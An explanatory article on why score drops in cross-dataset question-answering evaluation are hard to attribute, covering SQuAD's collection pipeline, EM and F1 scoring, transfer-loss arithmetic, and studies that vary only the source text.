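# Confounding factors in comparing generalisation across NLP datasets: collection procedure, interface, annotators and source text

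## What is measured when a model is tested on a different dataset?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, mostly measure progress with datasets, which are collections of examples that each come with an answer. They split a dataset into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. A model that scores well on the test set generalises in the sense that it can handle examples it has not seen before. But those examples come from the same texts as the training set, and the same kind of people produced them in the same way, so researchers can't tell from the score how the model will do on other data.

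Researchers often score a model on a dataset that another team built for the same task, which is called cross-dataset evaluation. In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) did this with ten reading-comprehension datasets, both with and without fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on new examples). Any difference between the kinds of examples used in training and in testing is called distribution shift, and it usually lowers scores. The drop is easy to measure but hard to explain, because two datasets for the same task can differ in who wrote the questions, how they wrote them, what they saw on screen and what they were reading, and any of these may affect the score.

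### From Wikipedia to a test set

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a convenient example of where such differences enter, because Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe step by step how they made it. It has 107,785 questions and tests extractive question answering, in which the model is given a passage and a question and has to copy out the span of words that answers the question. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

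The team took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how much other pages link to a page, and drew 536 of them at random. They split these into paragraphs, stripped out images, figures and tables, and removed paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), who repeated the whole process for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, learned from Rajpurkar that the team had adopted the length rule midway, so some shorter paragraphs remain in the data. The team randomly assigned whole articles to a training set (80%), a test set (10%) and a development set (10%), which researchers use to check a model while still working on it.

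The SQuAD team then hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, through Daemo, a platform that drew its workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes Mechanical Turk from the inside, as a marketplace where "requesters" posted tasks and more than 500,000 workers once signed up. SQuAD workers had to be in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and have a 97% acceptance rate. They earned $9 an hour.

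A worker read a paragraph, typed up to five questions about it into a text box and highlighted the answer to each, at a suggested pace of four minutes per paragraph. The instructions, which Miller and colleagues reproduce, included a sample paragraph about Beyoncé with good and bad questions. One bad question had ambiguous pronouns, and another had a very long answer. The team encouraged workers to use their own words, reminded them at the top of every paragraph, and blocked copying and pasting from the text.

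For the development and test sets, other workers then answered the same questions, so that each question had at least three answers. They saw the paragraphs and questions but not the earlier answers, and they had to select the shortest span that answered the question, or submit it unmarked if no span did. Finally, the team's code tidied the white space in answers, removed malformed ones and dropped any article left with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average.

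### Exact match and F1

SQuAD and many later question-answering studies score models with two metrics. Exact match (EM) is the share of the model's answers that are identical to a reference answer marked by a worker. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The lighthouse closed in March 1932 after a storm." The question is when the lighthouse closed, and the worker highlighted "March 1932". A model answers "in March 1932". The two strings differ, so EM is 0. For F1, precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, here 2 out of 3, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, here 2 out of 2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

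F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

When a question has several reference answers, the scoring script compares the model's answer with each of them and keeps the best result. It then averages these results over all the questions. So if a second worker had highlighted "in March 1932", the same model would have scored 1 on both measures.

### Four factors

SQuAD's makers could have settled almost any of these steps differently, and makers of other datasets did. Their choices fall under four factors.

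| Factor | Meaning | In SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Collection procedure | What annotators have to do, and how researchers train, pay and check them and give them feedback | Read a paragraph, ask up to five questions in your own words, mark the answers; four minutes, $9 an hour |
| Interface | How a given task appears on screen, including the order of questions, the number of screens and any suggested answers | Text box, highlighting tool, reminder at every paragraph, no copy and paste |
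| Annotator population | The people who write or label the examples, and how researchers recruit and select them | Experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the US or Canada |
| Source text | The corpus that supplies the passages | Prominent English Wikipedia articles |

Procedure and interface are the easiest of these factors to confuse. A workable test is to consider how two annotators would describe their assignments. If they would give the same description and only their screens differ, the difference is in the interface, but if the assignments differ, it is in the procedure. SQuAD's request that workers use their own words is part of the procedure, while the reminder and the blocked copy function are parts of the interface. Restoring copy and paste while keeping the request would change only the interface, though it might well lead to questions worded more like the passage.

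*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is a similar dataset built from CNN articles, but its question writers saw only each article's headline and summary points. Under the same test, this restriction counts as procedure rather than interface, because asking about an article one has not read is a different task from asking about a paragraph one can see.

The factors can also affect one another. Pay is part of the procedure, but a higher rate may attract different workers. Some of the original conditions can no longer be reproduced. Daemo had already shut down when Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's steps, and Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. A team that follows SQuAD's procedure today has to find annotators elsewhere, even if it doesn't intend to study the effect of changing them.

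### Confounders, and the complaint of 2020

A commuter tries a new route to work on the first day of the school holidays and arrives ten minutes early. The commuter cannot tell from one trip whether the new route or the change in traffic saved the time. The holiday is a confounder, a factor that differs along with the one under study and also affects the result. Both conditions have to hold. If the commuter also wore a new coat that day, the coat would not be a confounder, because it does not affect the journey time.

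Testing a model on a different dataset can change several factors at once. In 2020, Miller and colleagues looked at several studies, including Talmor and Berant's, that had trained question-answering models on one or more datasets and tested them on others. They pointed out that the test datasets differed simultaneously in question collection procedure, text origin, interface and crowdworker population. They called these differences "confounding factors that make it difficult to interpret performance differences across datasets". Datasets also differ in other factors they didn't name, such as passage length and the number of reference answers. In response, they built new SQuAD test sets and varied only the source text.

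A team that only wants to know whether its model does well enough on another dataset can use the score directly. Explaining why the score is lower is harder, because the datasets can differ in more than one way. If a model trained on SQuAD scores lower on NewsQA, the news prose may be the cause, but so may the questions, which were written by people who, unlike SQuAD's question writers, had not read the text.

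### What a lower score can mean

Even when only one factor changes, a lower score has several possible explanations. The new questions may be harder for both people and models. The model may transfer badly because it learned something that works on the old examples but fails on the new ones. Or the annotators may have followed a different convention for marking answers, or made more mistakes.

Testing people on both datasets is an obvious way to compare their difficulty. Trischler and colleagues gave four English speakers 1,000 questions from NewsQA and 1,000 from SQuAD. The speakers' average F1, on a scale of 100, was 80.7 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA, a gap of about 11 points. On the same questions, the team's own neural model scored 68.5 and 50.1, a gap of about 18. Poor transfer cannot explain the model's gap, because the team trained the model separately for each dataset. If the human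 gap is a fair measure of the extra difficulty of NewsQA, that difficulty accounts for more than half of the model's gap.

Human scores are a fair basis for comparing datasets only if the same people answer both and are scored the same way. The SQuAD development set has at least three human F1 scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues got 90.5 by treating the second crowd answer to each question as the human's attempt and the other answers as the reference. Trischler's four speakers got 80.7. In the 2020 replication, the researchers answered the questions themselves and averaged 95.1, after each had answered 500 practice questions and compared the results with the reference answers. These scores span 14 points, which is more than the 11-point difference between Trischler's SQuAD score and the human score of 69.4 for NewsQA. Using Rajpurkar's 90.5 for SQuAD instead nearly doubles that difference, to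 21 points.

The practice questions presumably taught the authors little about reading English, but they did show them how much detail SQuAD's answers usually include, which is a labelling convention. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human mismatches came from non-essential phrases, as when one person marks "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". By the formula above, that pair earns an F1 of 0.67 and an EM of 0, though neither person has misunderstood anything. Trischler and colleagues gave the same explanation for their testers' low EM on NewsQA, 46.5 against 65.0 on SQuAD. Some of the apparent difficulty in the human scores may therefore be disagreement about where an answer begins and ends. A model that has learned one dataset's labelling conventions will lose points in the same way on a dataset with different conventions.

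Label errors are a separate issue, and they seem modest in SQuAD. The SQuAD paper reports a manual check of 192 development examples, in which 6.1% had either no unique answer or a crowd answer that the checkers disagreed with. When Miller and colleagues removed bad questions and answers by hand from two of their new test sets, average model scores changed by less than one F1 point. These results are reassuring about data from this particular pipeline, but they are little evidence about datasets that other teams collected under other rules.

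Part of this can be put in mathematical terms. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, sorts distribution shifts by whether they change the inputs, written p(x), the correct output for a given input, written p(y|x), or both. In question answering, x is the passage with its question and y is the answer. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use the distinction to split a rise in a model's error into three amounts. Write L(a, b) for the average error when the inputs come from a and the correct outputs follow b, and let "shared" stand for the inputs that are common in both the old data and the new. Then

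L(new, new) − L(old, old) =
[L(shared, old) − L(old, old)]
+ [L(shared, new) − L(shared, old)]
+ [L(new, new) − L(shared, new)]

The top bracket is large when the new data has more of the inputs that the model already found difficult to predict. The middle bracket measures the effect of a change in the relation between input and output, with the inputs held fixed. The bottom bracket is large when the model fails on inputs that were rare or absent in training. In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment from census records is trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds for whom the model was often wrong in West Virginia, similar people may have different chances of being employed there, or the state may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. To find the inputs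 that the two states share, the method trains a second model to predict which state a record comes from, and gives most weight to records that this model cannot clearly assign to either state.

All three amounts describe one model's errors, so finding out whether a dataset is also hard for people still requires human scores. Cai and colleagues also ran their tests on census tables and satellite images, where deciding that two inputs are alike is a different problem from deciding it for two passages of text. The brackets do not correspond one-to-one with the four factors. A new source text mainly changes the inputs, and a new rule for marking spans changes the correct outputs, but a new way of collecting questions can easily change both.

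## Why can a score gap between two existing datasets not be traced to one cause?

Question-answering models can lose more than half their score on a different dataset. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on SQuAD, where it reached an F1 of 86.5. The same model scored 56.2 on QuAC, in which a student questions a teacher about a Wikipedia article, and 35.6 on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

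These two losses are less alike than they look, because training on similar questions removed most of the loss on TriviaQA but left most of the loss on QuAC. When the team trained BERT on several datasets together, including QuAC and TriviaQA, its TriviaQA score rose from 35.6 to 72.5, but its QuAC score rose only from 56.2 to 60.0.

Talmor and Berant trained models on five large datasets, one of them in two versions, and tested them on ten. They took 75,000 training examples from each dataset to keep the amount of training data equal. Even with the best choice of outside training data, scores were on average 31.5% lower than those of models trained on the target dataset. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tried every pairing of five datasets, and on each test set the model trained on that dataset did best.

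In the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019), ten teams trained systems on six datasets and the organisers scored them on twelve others. The winning system averaged an F1 of 84.1 on the six training datasets and 72.5 on the other twelve.

### How seven of the datasets differ

The studies draw on an overlapping pool of datasets that were built in very different ways. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gathered 95,000 questions from 14 quiz websites and only then looked for documents that contained the answers. *SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) similarly started with questions from the television show *Jeopardy!* and attached about 50 Google snippets to each. *HotpotQA* (2018) has multi-hop questions, which require a reader to combine facts from more than one paragraph, and paid bonuses to its most productive workers. Natural Questions consists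 of real Google searches. DROP, as described in *ORB* (Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2019), has questions that call for simple arithmetic or comparison.

| Dataset | Collection procedure | Interface for answers | Question writers | Source text | Passage length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Workers read a paragraph and ask about it | Highlight a span | Mechanical Turk workers | Wikipedia | 137 |
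| NewsQA | Workers read only a headline and summary; others answer | Click on words in the article | Crowdworkers | CNN articles | 599 |
| TriviaQA | Existing quiz questions; software finds documents | None: answers came with the questions | Trivia enthusiasts | Web pages, Wikipedia | 784 |
| SearchQA | Existing quiz questions; Google finds snippets | None: answers came with the questions | *Jeopardy!* writers | Web snippets | 749 |
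| HotpotQA | Workers read two linked paragraphs and ask about both | Mark a span of whole words | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 232 |
| Natural Questions | Real searches; workers answer from a Wikipedia page | Mark a passage, then a span inside it | Google users | Wikipedia | 153 |
| DROP | Workers ask questions that need reasoning about quantities | Give spans, a number or a date | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 243 |

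The lengths are averages from the MRQA competition, which cut off every passage at 800 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). No two rows differ in only one column.

Grouping the datasets by a single property doesn't solve this problem. Fisch and colleagues compared held-out datasets whose questions were independent of the passage with those whose question writers had worked from it. The winning system's averages were close, at 73.0 on the five independent datasets and 72.2 on the seven others. But one of the five, RelationExtraction, has passages of only 30 tokens and questions that a program generated from templates. The system scored 88.9 on it and averaged 69.0 on the other four, which is lower than its average on the seven.

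### SQuAD and NewsQA, in numbers

Talmor and Berant's exact-match scores for BERT allow a closer look at one pair.

| Training data | Score on SQuAD | Score on NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 |

A model trained on SQuAD loses 46.2 points when it moves to NewsQA. It would be a mistake to put all of that down to poor generalisation, because a model trained on NewsQA gets only 46.0 there. The loss splits into two amounts:

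78.0 − 31.8 = (78.0 − 46.0) + (46.0 − 31.8) = 32.0 + 14.2

The 32.0 points remain even when BERT is trained on the target dataset, so they reflect a difference in how well it can learn the two datasets. The other 14.2 points, which can be called the transfer loss, come from training on a different dataset instead of the target.

In the opposite direction, the raw change in score is a misleading measure of generalisation. The model trained on NewsQA scores 14.4 points higher on SQuAD than on NewsQA, but its SQuAD score is 17.6 points below that of the model trained on SQuAD, so its transfer loss is the larger of the two.

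Human difficulty accounts for part of the 32.0-point gap. Trischler and colleagues' four testers scored 11 F1 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, and 18.5 points lower on exact match, the measure used here. That leaves 13.5 points unexplained, though this is a rough estimate because the testers answered only a sample of the questions and had no training on either dataset's labels. BERT's 46.0 on NewsQA almost equals the testers' score, but its 78.0 on SQuAD is 13 points above theirs. It had probably learned where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and end an answer, since a 2018 model is unlikely to have read Wikipedia better than people did.

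Other teams' results provide a check on the split between the two amounts. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Reading Comprehension* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other, as Sen and Saffari did.

| Study and measure | Total loss, SQuAD to NewsQA | Remains with training on NewsQA | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmor and Berant, exact match | 46.2 | 32.0 | 14.2 |
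| Cao and colleagues, exact match | 39.8 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, F1 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Sen and Saffari, F1 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 19.0 |

About two-thirds of the loss remains after training on the target in the top three rows, but less than half does in Sen and Saffari's results. The choice of measure can't explain this, since Cao and colleagues got similar proportions with both. A likelier reason is that Sen and Saffari kept questions that have no answer in the passage. Crowdworkers deliberately wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions to look plausible, whereas many of NewsQA's arose because the writers had not seen the article. A model that learns to recognise the first kind may be poor at recognising the second. Whatever the cause, a researcher's decision about which questions to keep can change the apparent transfer loss by several points, even when the datasets have the same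 names.

### Why the 14.2 points can't be divided

Suppose that each of the four factors adds some amount to the transfer loss, and that the amounts simply add up:

source text + procedure + interface + annotators = 14.2

This is one equation with four unknowns. Here are two invented solutions:

| Factor | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Collection procedure | 2.0 | 11.5 |
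| Interface | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Annotators | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 14.2 | 14.2 |

Both fit the scores perfectly, but they imply different remedies. Under A, the model needs practice with news prose, while under B it needs practice with questions from people who haven't read the article, and more news would hardly help. Infinitely many other solutions also fit, including some with negative amounts, which would occur if CNN's prose were easier for the model than Wikipedia's. A gap of zero could likewise hide two large effects that cancel out.

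More datasets help only if they combine the factors in new ways. Suppose a third dataset used NewsQA's procedure and interface, similar annotators, and articles from another news site. It would differ from SQuAD in the same four factors as NewsQA does, so its equation would have the same left-hand side. A hundred such datasets would give a very precise estimate of the total but still not distinguish A from B.

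The general rule comes from linear algebra. Give each comparison a row with a 1 for every factor that changes and a 0 for every factor that stays the same, and stack the rows into a matrix X. If b is the list of unknown effects and g the list of measured gaps, then

X b = g

The number of independent comparisons is the rank of X, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. If the rank is smaller than the number of factors, some list v, not all zeros, satisfies X v = 0. Adding any multiple of v to b leaves every predicted gap unchanged, so b has no unique solution, however large the datasets are. For SQuAD and NewsQA, X is the single row (1, 1, 1, 1), and adding v = (−9.5, 9.5, 0, 0) turns solution A into solution B.

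That is the optimistic case, because it assumes that the effects are additive and that each factor has only two settings. If the effect of a headline-only procedure depends on whether the text is news or an encyclopaedia, the interaction needs its own term. Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations, so fully describing how the others differ from SQuAD's combination takes 15 numbers instead of 4. Source text has three settings in the table above, which raises the number further. The same requirement applies to regression over many datasets.

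Further training on the target dataset doesn't separate the causes either. When Talmor and Berant trained the SQuAD model on up to 15,000 NewsQA examples, its NewsQA score rose from 31.8 to 41.2, recovering 9.4 of the 14.2 points lost in transfer. But each example contains news prose, a question from someone who hadn't read the article and an answer marked in NewsQA's way, so any of these may explain the gain.

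Measuring a property of the questions has a similar limitation. Sen and Saffari calculated what share of a question's words also appear in the passage. When the share was high, more of their five models answered correctly, but fewer correctly identified questions that had no answer. Word overlap may well help to explain why models trained on other datasets score up to 53.5 on SQuAD but no more than 21.6 on QuAC. But several factors affect overlap. Writers who can see the passage tend to reuse its words, a blocked copy function discourages this, and careful workers may paraphrase more than hurried ones. A longer passage is also more likely to contain any given word.

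Deliberately changing one factor can narrow the possible causes of a gap in a way that further scoring of the original datasets cannot. NewsQA's passages are far longer than SQuAD's, and Trischler and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference in difficulty. They used a simple method that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving more weight to rare words. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD's questions and 35.4% of NewsQA's. They then joined neighbouring SQuAD passages. With nine passages joined, the texts averaged about 40 sentences and accuracy was still 71.0%. For this method, then, length accounts for about 8 of the 44 points, though long passages might affect a neural model more or less.

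### Talmor and Berant's explanation, and a rival

Talmor and Berant attributed poor generalisation to differences between datasets in the language of the document, the language of the question and the type of language phenomenon tested, such as multi-hop reasoning. They argued that scores fall further as more of these differ.

Their evidence includes a map of the datasets. For each pair, they divided the score of a model transferred from one dataset to the other by the score of a model trained on the target, did the same in the other direction, and added the two ratios. A higher sum pulls two datasets closer on the map. SQuAD and NewsQA get 31.8/46.0 + 60.4/78.0 = 1.47. SQuAD and HotpotQA get 11.8/24.2 + 54.5/78.0 = 1.19, although both use Wikipedia as their source.

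SQuAD is closer to NewsQA, which has different source text, than to HotpotQA, which has the same source text. Talmor and Berant attribute this to the fact that most questions in SQuAD and NewsQA are about simple relations in a single document, while HotpotQA's questions need multi-hop reasoning. This is plausible, but in the version of HotpotQA they used, a search system had also picked ten paragraphs for each question, and the questions are on average twice as long as SQuAD's. Either difference could lower a model's score even if the model had no trouble with the reasoning.

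Results on DROP give better evidence that reasoning contributes to the gap. A model trained on HotpotQA scored 9.1 on DROP, and one trained on SQuAD scored 5.5. The comparison is more informative because all three datasets use Wikipedia text and questions written by crowdworkers, which keeps those two factors roughly constant. However, even a model trained on DROP itself scored only 17.9.

Cao and colleagues drew a similar map from six datasets and concluded that the form of the question matters as well as the text. Their datasets clustered more by question form than by text. Two of the six contain fill-in-the-blank questions, which a program made by deleting a name from a news summary. One of these two uses CNN articles, as NewsQA does, but a BERT model trained on it scored 9.4 on NewsQA, while the SQuAD model scored 40.0 despite never having trained on a news article. Talmor and Berant's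 ten datasets included no fill-in-the-blank questions of this kind, and on their map the datasets with web snippets cluster together and those with Wikipedia text lie near one another. Which factor looks most important evidently depends in part on which datasets a team includes.

### The TriviaQA comparison

The closest thing to a controlled contrast in MultiQA uses only TriviaQA. Talmor and Berant paired its questions with Google snippets in one version and with Wikipedia pages in another, and trained BERT on 75,000 examples of each. The exact-match scores were:

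| Training passages | Tested with Google snippets | Tested with Wikipedia pages |
|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 60.7 | 43.3 |
| Wikipedia pages | 48.4 | 50.1 |

The transfer loss is 12.3 points for the Wikipedia model on snippets and 6.8 for the snippet model on Wikipedia. The questions are the same in both cases, so the losses can't come from their wording, their writers or the way those writers worked. Talmor and Berant therefore read the losses as the effect of the context alone. Results on a version with Bing snippets support this reading, because changing the search engine did not lower the score but changing the kind of text did. On that version, the model trained with Google snippets scored 53.6, slightly more than the 53.1 of a model trained with Bing snippets, while the Wikipedia model scored 44.6.

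"Context" still covers more than source text. Joshi and colleagues found web documents by searching Bing for each question, and Wikipedia pages with a program that recognised the people, places and things the question mentions. Talmor and Berant's snippets are short extracts that a search engine chose for their relevance to the question, while the Wikipedia pages are articles about something in it. The answer may also appear in several web results, whereas Joshi and colleagues expected Wikipedia to state most facts once. A model may therefore score higher on web results because it has more chances to find the answer, regardless of how the text is written.

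The two versions also differ in how many of their questions can be answered from the documents provided. Joshi and colleagues kept any document that contained the answer's words, and a manual check showed that the documents had enough information to answer 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia pages and 75.4% of those with web documents. Their release had Wikipedia examples for only about 78,000 of the 95,000 questions, so the training questions in Talmor and Berant's two versions may not match exactly.

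The size of the effect also depends on the model. When trained and tested on the same version, BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia, scored 10.6 points lower with Wikipedia pages than with Google snippets. The difference was 17.3 points for DocQA, an older model without that pretraining. An estimate of the effect of Wikipedia text based on BERT's scores would therefore partly reflect its pretraining.

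### Inference and abusive language

The same problem occurs in natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When Yogatama and colleagues trained BERT on several tasks at once, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the Stanford dataset SNLI and 81.1% on its successor MultiNLI. The model was trained on both, so the gap is a difference in difficulty and not a transfer loss, but its cause is no clearer. SNLI's starting sentences are photo captions, while MultiNLI's come from sources as varied as fiction and telephone conversations. This change of source also required different instructions, because SNLI's writers had been told that each sentence described a photo, which made no sense for a telephone call. The gap could therefore come from the source text, the instructions or both.

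In hate speech detection, the choice of posts can create a confounder. Random samples contain few abusive posts, so many teams search for particular topics or words instead. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that this focused sampling produces biased datasets, and that classifiers' scores fall sharply in more realistic tests. In one widely used Twitter dataset, a few users wrote most of the abusive posts, so a classifier could do well by learning those users' favourite subjects. If it then fails on a randomly sampled dataset, the failure can't be traced to one cause, because the topics, the authors and the share of openly abusive posts have all changed.

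## How much do scores change when only the source text changes?

Measuring the effect of source text requires collecting questions in the same way on several kinds of text. In 2020, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection steps on Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new test sets. The models lost an average of 1.5 F1 points on the new Wikipedia questions and 17.4 on the Amazon ones.

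### How the team matched the test sets

For the Wikipedia set, the team drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers used, leaving out any already in the public SQuAD data. They took the versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later changes in the language would not add another difference. The newspaper articles are from 2015 and the Reddit posts from January 2016. The reviews come from Amazon's "Home and Kitchen" category, so the results may not hold for reviews of other products, such as novels.

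Differences in passage length could have confounded the comparison. Newspaper paragraphs are much shorter than Wikipedia's, so the team joined some to the paragraph that followed. They then sampled passages from every source to match SQuAD's distribution of lengths in characters. The Reddit and Amazon passages still have slightly more words, but the team found this did not explain the lower scores.

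Crowdworkers used SQuAD's original interface and instructions and had to meet the same entry requirements. Pay rose from $9 to $9.60 an hour, in line with inflation. The team also hired workers directly through Mechanical Turk because Daemo had closed, and each task covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article because workers preferred shorter jobs.

The models came from SQuAD's public leaderboard, where their F1 scores ranged from 54.7 to 95.1. Teams had to upload runnable code to enter, so Miller and colleagues could test each model with its original settings. For a human baseline, three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new test set and from SQuAD's development set, using the same interface as the crowdworkers.

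### Three parts of a change in score

Call the original test set S, and let D be the much larger population of questions of which S is a sample. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its population. If L is a model's average error, here 100 minus its F1, then

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

Miller and colleagues write this with the signs reversed. In the form above, a drop in score is a positive number.

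L(D) − L(S) is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had tested models on the same SQuAD questions for years and kept the versions that scored best. Some may have scored best because they happened to suit these particular questions. Their scores on S would then be too high, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), is the difference in the model's error between the two populations. It includes any effect of the source text and any effect of an imperfectly repeated procedure. The remaining amount, L(S′) − L(D′), is the sampling gap (the paper calls it the generalization gap), which comes from chance in which examples were drawn. It is small here, since the 95% confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set averaged ±0.6 F1.

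With one new test set, a researcher sees only the sum. With two, the original score cancels out:

[L(Amazon) − L(S)] − [L(new Wikipedia) − L(S)] = L(Amazon) − L(new Wikipedia)

Adaptive overfitting to the old questions therefore can't affect the result. The two changes to the collection procedure can't affect it either, provided they had the same effect on both kinds of text.

### The new Wikipedia set as a control

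The new Wikipedia test set measures how much scores change when only the collection procedure is repeated. On average, models scored 1.5 F1 points lower on this set than on the original test set, and 95% of them were within 2.7 points of their original score. Without this comparison, a drop on Amazon reviews might have come from the reviews or from hiring different workers three years later.

When new scores are plotted against old ones, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, which is evidence against adaptive overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they had the longest history of test results behind them, and the plot should have flattened at the top. The best models did lose slightly more than the weakest, and XLNet, a 2019 language model at the top of the leaderboard, lost 2.7 points. But the three human testers, who had not been competing on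 the leaderboard, also lost 2.7 points. The likelier explanation is that the new questions are slightly harder, or their reference answers slightly less consistent.

The control matters more for exact match, where the average model lost 4.6 points on the new Wikipedia set. This may be because the new annotators ended their answers in slightly different places, which lowers exact match more than F1.

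### Newspapers, Reddit posts and reviews

| New test set | Average drop from original SQuAD (F1) | Drop beyond the control | Slope of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | – | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 12.5 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 15.9 | 1.36 |

The published averages are drops from the score on the original test set. Subtracting the drop on the control set gives a better estimate of the effect of the text, but it is approximate because a few models could not run on every set.

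A slope of 1 means that a model ten points better than another on SQuAD is also ten points better on the new set. On Amazon reviews, a ten-point advantage on SQuAD grows to 13.6 points, so the scores of models that do well on SQuAD drop less there than those of weaker models. The lines fit closely, with R² (the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.99.

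Human scores help show whether the new questions are simply harder. The next table compares them with the scores of BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two standard versions.

| Test set | BERT-Large | Humans | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 92.7 | 95.1 | 2.4 |
| New Wikipedia | 90.8 | 92.4 | 1.6 |
| *New York Times* | 90.6 | 95.0 | 4.4 |
| Reddit | 81.2 | 92.2 | 11.0 |
| Amazon | 80.8 | 92.1 | 11.3 |

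BERT-Large scores 11.9 points lower on Amazon reviews than on the original test set, and humans score 3.0 points lower. Compared with the new Wikipedia set, BERT-Large still loses 10.0 points on Amazon, so nearly all of its loss came with the change of text. Humans lose only 0.3 points, which is no evidence of a difference because each person's score is uncertain by more than a point. Nearly all of the human loss came from repeating the procedure, so the comparison with the original set overstates how much harder reviews are for humans.

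BERT-Large scored about the same on the *New York Times* set as on the new Wikipedia set, but people scored 2.6 points higher on the newspaper questions. If those questions are easier, BERT-Large should have scored higher on them too, and its similar score reflects a small loss from the change of text.

### The effect depends on the model

AllenNLP BiDAF, a version of a 2016 model, scored 77.2 on SQuAD, 76.5 on the new Wikipedia set and 56.2 on Amazon. The drop from the new Wikipedia set to Amazon was 20.3 points, twice the drop for BERT-Large. Delphi, a 2019 MRQA competition entry trained on SQuAD and five other datasets, dropped only 4.5 points between the same two sets, from 92.2 to 87.7. The reviews, questions and annotators were the same for all three models.

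Part of this difference depends on whether one compares points lost or proportional growth in error. BiDAF loses 20.3 F1 points and BERT-Large loses 10.0, which suggests that BiDAF is far less robust. However, error (100 minus F1) roughly doubles for both models, from 23.5 to 43.8 for BiDAF and from 9.2 to 19.2 for BERT-Large. Delphi does better on both measures, and its error grows by a factor of 1.6. Training on more datasets may not explain Delphi's advantage, because many of the other MRQA models that Miller and colleagues tested were hardly more robust than ordinary SQuAD models.

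XLNet was an outlier on newspaper text. It led the leaderboard with an F1 of 95.1 and did well on the new Wikipedia set, but scored 84.4 on the *New York Times* set, a drop of 10.7 points that left it behind 33 other models. A close relative, XLNet-123, lost only 2.2. XLNet's exact-match score fell by nearly 40 points. If about 40% of its answers stopped matching exactly and F1 fell by only 10.7 points, those answers must still have averaged an F1 of roughly 70. XLNet was apparently finding the right place in the article and then copying a little too much or too little. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual characters or punctuation, but standardising these didn't remove the drop. Someone who had tested only XLNet would have concluded that newspapers are hard for SQuAD models in general.

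### Harder text or poor transfer?

BERT-Large's 10-point loss on Amazon could come partly from Amazon being harder and partly from transfer loss, as BERT's loss from SQuAD to NewsQA did. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) call the total loss the source drop and the transfer loss the target drop.

Miller and colleagues collected test sets but no training sets, so a target drop can't be calculated from their data. The human scores are only a partial substitute. They show that people find reviews about as easy as Wikipedia, but a question that is easy for people can still be hard for a model, even one trained on thousands like it.

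Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark in which every kind of text has its own training set. For question answering, they had people sort SQuAD's articles into six topics, such as history and technology, so all the questions came from the same collection effort. Across seven tasks and more than 14,000 pairings of training and test text, they found that a large source drop often came from moving to harder text. But they found sizeable drops in every task, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

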